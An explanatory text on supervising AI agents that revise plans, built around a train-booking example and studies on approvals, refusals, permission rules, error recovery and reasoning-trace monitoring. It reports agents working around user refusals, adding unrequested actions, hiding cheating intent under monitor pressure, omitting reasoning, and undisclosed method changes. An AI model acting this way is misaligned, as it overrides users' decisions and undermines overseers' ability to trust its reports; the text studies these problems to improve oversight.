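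Software can enforce a plan's structure. When Oota and colleagues ran plans through programs built for each type of plan, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. But the type that did best on ALFWorld requires carrying out several candidate plans in full and keeping the best result, which a booking agent can't do with real purchases.

Agents also depart from plans that people give them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 software repair attempts by an agent running on four models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. One model, Devstral-small, consistently followed this order but added other activities, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps reduced violations and raised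 the success rate. However, a poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so following a plan strictly isn't always desirable.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues measured compliance with the score

(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it began in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the total number of phases, planned or added. Suppose the booking plan has four phases, and the agent completes them in order but also opens an account in the user's name. Fidelity is 4/5, so the score is 0.93. This kind of score is useful for comparing models, but the supervisor still needs to know that the agent opened an account.

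People often approve plans without reading them closely. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or clicked through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the result or expected to inspect the code later. That may be reasonable for code, but it's risky when the agent is making a purchase.

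Felder and colleagues then built a review tool that shows a plan's assumptions, main decisions and completion checks, and lets the reader comment on each one. Sixteen developers reviewed one plan with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With the tool, they made more requests for tests or evidence (20 compared with 6) and more corrections to what the software should do (15 compared with 7). But reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with the tool, compared with 8.2 in plan mode. The developers were more willing to let the agent proceed after using the tool, although their scores on a three-question quiz were not significantly better. A clearer presentation may therefore increase confidence more than understanding.

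Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision. They kept 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added with the tool, and 11 of the 18 added in plan mode. The tool's workflow required the agent to record evidence for each check, which may explain part of the difference. The commitments also differed in kind, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Every implementation passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, including one that left out the planned web and mobile changes, so a supervisor can't tell from this sort of final-goal check whether the agent carried out the plan.

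Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change. If the agent did this for every small revision, people would soon stop reading the requests. A narrower rule is to treat an approval as covering a goal, a set of resources and a set of irreversible actions, instead of a list of steps. If these are G, R and I in the approved plan and G′, R′ and I′ in the revised one, the agent can continue without asking as long as

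G′ = G, R′ ⊆ R and I′ ⊆ I.

In words, the goal stays the same, and the revised plan uses no resource and takes no irreversible action that the approved plan didn't include. Resources include money, accounts, personal data and the companies that receive them. For the booking, the rule works like this:

| Revision | What changes | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the railway's site for the same train | Only the steps | No |
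| Correct a mistyped date | Only the steps | No |
| Give the saved card to the railway's site | Another company receives the card details | Yes |
| Buy a non-refundable fare for 150 euros | The user can't undo the purchase | Yes |
| Travel a day later | The goal | Yes |

The software around the agent should make this comparison where possible, for example by blocking payments to any seller the user hasn't approved. If the agent alone decides which changes matter, its misjudgements may go unnoticed.

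### What a refusal rules out

The booking agent now asks whether it may give the saved card to the railway's site, and the user refuses. The agent finds that the site also accepts a digital wallet, which charges the same card without revealing its number. Paying by wallet solves the problem if the user was worried about the card number, but it evades the refusal if the user doesn't trust the seller, and the agent can't tell from a plain "no" which reason the user had.

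Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and found an example of this confusion. One interviewee had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging with it. The agent stopped asking but carried on. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether the new route still respected them. This is one person's recollection, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

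Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. For instance, a user might forbid an agent to read a password file, or forbid any action that requires the password. The distinction is especially useful for agents trained on final-goal reward, which have practice finding another route when an action fails. The software should also attach each refusal to the whole task, so it still applies after the agent revises its plan. In the booking example, the user clarifies that the agent may use the wallet but may not buy a non-refundable fare. The agent then chooses a refundable fare for 180 euros.

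Clearer choices help only if people read the requests. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely when the stakes were higher, as with requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges. A request should therefore state whether the user can undo the action.

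Standing rules could reduce the number of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Everyone supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it attempted 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass.

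One group decided whether to allow each action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Decide on every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
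| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Under most of the rules, people still had to decide on each action as it came up. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and, when asked, approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

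People who chose "never" didn't see requests of that kind, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive. This doesn't explain the overall result, because even counting the automatic blocks, 60.4% of unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with about 40% in the group that decided on everything. People may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the rules group, which makes the comparison weaker than a fully randomised one.

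A rule written for the task can allow the requested train ticket without also allowing a lounge pass, which a general rule about spending can't do. It might allow one payment of up to 200 euros for a refundable ticket on the agreed route, and require the agent to get approval for anything else. The user would approve the expected purchase in advance and could focus on real changes of plan, though Yan didn't test rules of this kind.

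### When to step in

The agent swaps the day and month on the railway's site and finds no trains. The user could correct the date immediately or wait to see whether the agent notices.

In ReInBench, the October 2026 collection of records by Duan and colleagues, agents recovered from about half of their errors without help. The rate was 54.8% on a set of mainly desktop tasks and 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. Recovery typically took two steps on the first set and three on the second, although the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps.

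In attempts with errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These are only associations because nobody intervened in the attempts, so helping an agent with its remaining errors might not raise its success rate to 60%.

One reason is that the groups contain different kinds of attempt. If an agent has a 50% chance of recovering from each error, it recovers from every error in half of the attempts with one error but in only an eighth of those with three. Attempts with full recovery therefore tend to have fewer errors, and probably easier tasks. An attempt with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, which may explain why these attempts did no better than those without any recovery. Success also requires recovery by definition in some cases, because an agent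 can't reach the goal without getting past an error that blocks it. To measure the effect of help, researchers would have to provide it after a randomly chosen half of similar errors.

Duan and colleagues also built ReCoF, a method for predicting whether an agent will recover from an error. It uses the goal and up to five recent steps, and combines classifiers trained on past recoveries with a language model's assessment. Across three agents, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agent never repaired, compared with 44% to 57% for a language model asked directly. About 30% of ReCoF's warnings were about errors the agent later repaired. The test started from errors that annotators had already found, whereas a live system would first have to detect them.

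Such predictions can direct a supervisor's attention to the errors most likely to persist. They don't show whether help would work or how much harm waiting would do. Stepping in is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × h × L > c,

where q is the chance that the agent recovers alone, h is the chance that help repairs an error the agent wouldn't have repaired, L is the loss from an unrepaired error and c is the cost of interrupting.

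Suppose an interruption takes 2 minutes of the user's time and help works 80% of the time. A wrong date in a search form wastes 5 minutes if it isn't repaired, and the agent repairs 70% of such errors itself. Stepping in then saves 0.3 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.2 minutes on average, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes, so the user should wait.

The result is different if the agent is about to buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date. If the user considers this as bad as losing 200 minutes, stepping in saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 minutes on average, even if the agent would notice 95% of such mistakes before paying. A sensible policy is therefore to give the agent a few steps to repair errors it can undo, and check every irreversible action before it happens. In the example, the user waits, and the agent corrects the date two steps later.

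### Reading the reasoning trace

Before paying, the agent writes in its reasoning trace that it has checked the refund conditions. The user has to decide whether to rely on that statement.

One advantage of final-goal reward here is that the checker scores only the booking, not the reasoning. Two attempts that take the same actions get the same score, even if one trace describes the conditions as unclear and the other sounds thorough. Training therefore gives the model no direct incentive to make its trace look better than its behaviour. If a judge also scored the reasoning, the model could get a higher reward just by changing its words.

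Training still indirectly affects the wording of the reasoning trace. As the echo trap and template collapse showed, it can spread stock phrases and make the reasoning stop depending on what the agent has seen. The agent can also earn the reward with a trace that is false or incomplete. Other stages of training may score the text itself.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when training judges a model's written reasoning, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used a monitor to reduce the model's reward if its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but hid its intent, which anyone reading the reasoning could have mistaken for better behaviour. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's written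 reasoning.

A supervisor can still use the trace to decide whether to stop an agent. Using those judgements in training is dangerous, because penalising or discarding attempts with suspicious reasoning favours attempts whose reasoning doesn't reveal the problem.

Traces may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds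 that some are weakening faster than expected.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes findings that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working and are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The omission tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes skipped or reduced their review of the trace because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

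A worrying trace is a good reason to stop an agent, but the user still needs to check the agent's work when the trace is reassuring. The booking agent's claim about the refund conditions is useful mainly because the user can verify it. The user can see in the log whether the agent opened the conditions, and on the payment page which fare it selected. Both confirm the claim, so the user lets the agent pay 180 euros.

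### Reviewing the record afterwards

A final check that the goal was met can miss a problem the agent introduced while recovering from a failure. A reviewer can look for such problems afterwards in the record of the run, but long records are difficult to review, even for language models.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 real programming sessions in which the user had objected to one of the agent's decisions. They cut each record off before the objection and asked eight models to identify the decision the user should have checked. On average, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in about 51% of sessions. For three of the models, the average fell from 66.7% for the shortest third of the records to 42.2% for the longest third.

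Sun and colleagues improved these results by organising the record before the model read it. A program links each user request to the actions that followed and the agent's response, keeps references to the original text, and groups these entries by task. This raised the average across the eight models to about 56%, and the three-model average for the longest records to 53%. The models still often missed the evidence, so an automatic review may miss important decisions.

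The researchers also added reviews to Codex. One of them, the "adjustment review", checks whether a change of plan needs further testing, disclosure to the user or approval. In one research task, a failure led to a fallback that ran the problems one at a time but also changed how the program set the random numbers for each problem, so the experiment no longer followed its original method. With the review, Codex found the change, told the user and restored the original settings, whereas without it Codex did not disclose the problem. Sun and colleagues present only five cases across all their types of review, which show what such reviews can find but not how reliably.

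The best places to start reviewing an agent that revises its plans are the points where the plan changed. The software should record what prompted each change, which steps the agent replaced, and whether the goal, resources or irreversible actions changed. It should also keep every approval and refusal. Felder and colleagues recommend separating the agent's account of its work from independent checks, because the agent may report a check it never made.

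The record of the booking might look like this:

| Event | What the software recorded | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| The travel site's payment page returned an error | The agent had submitted the card details but received no confirmation | Whether the payment went through anyway |
| The agent moved to the railway's site | The goal stayed the same | Whether it only searched before asking for approval |
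| The user refused the saved card | The user allowed the wallet but ruled out non-refundable fares | Whether later actions respected both decisions |
| The agent corrected the date | The second search used a different date from the first | Whether the new date matched the request |
| The agent paid 180 euros | It bought a refundable return ticket | Whether this was the only ticket |

The ticket meets the goal, so the final check gives the attempt a score of 1. But the bank statement shows that the travel site took the first payment despite the error, and the user now has two tickets. The user approved the second purchase assuming that the first had failed. The agent should have stated this assumption in its request for approval and checked for an existing booking before paying again. Both tickets are refundable, so the user can still cancel one.
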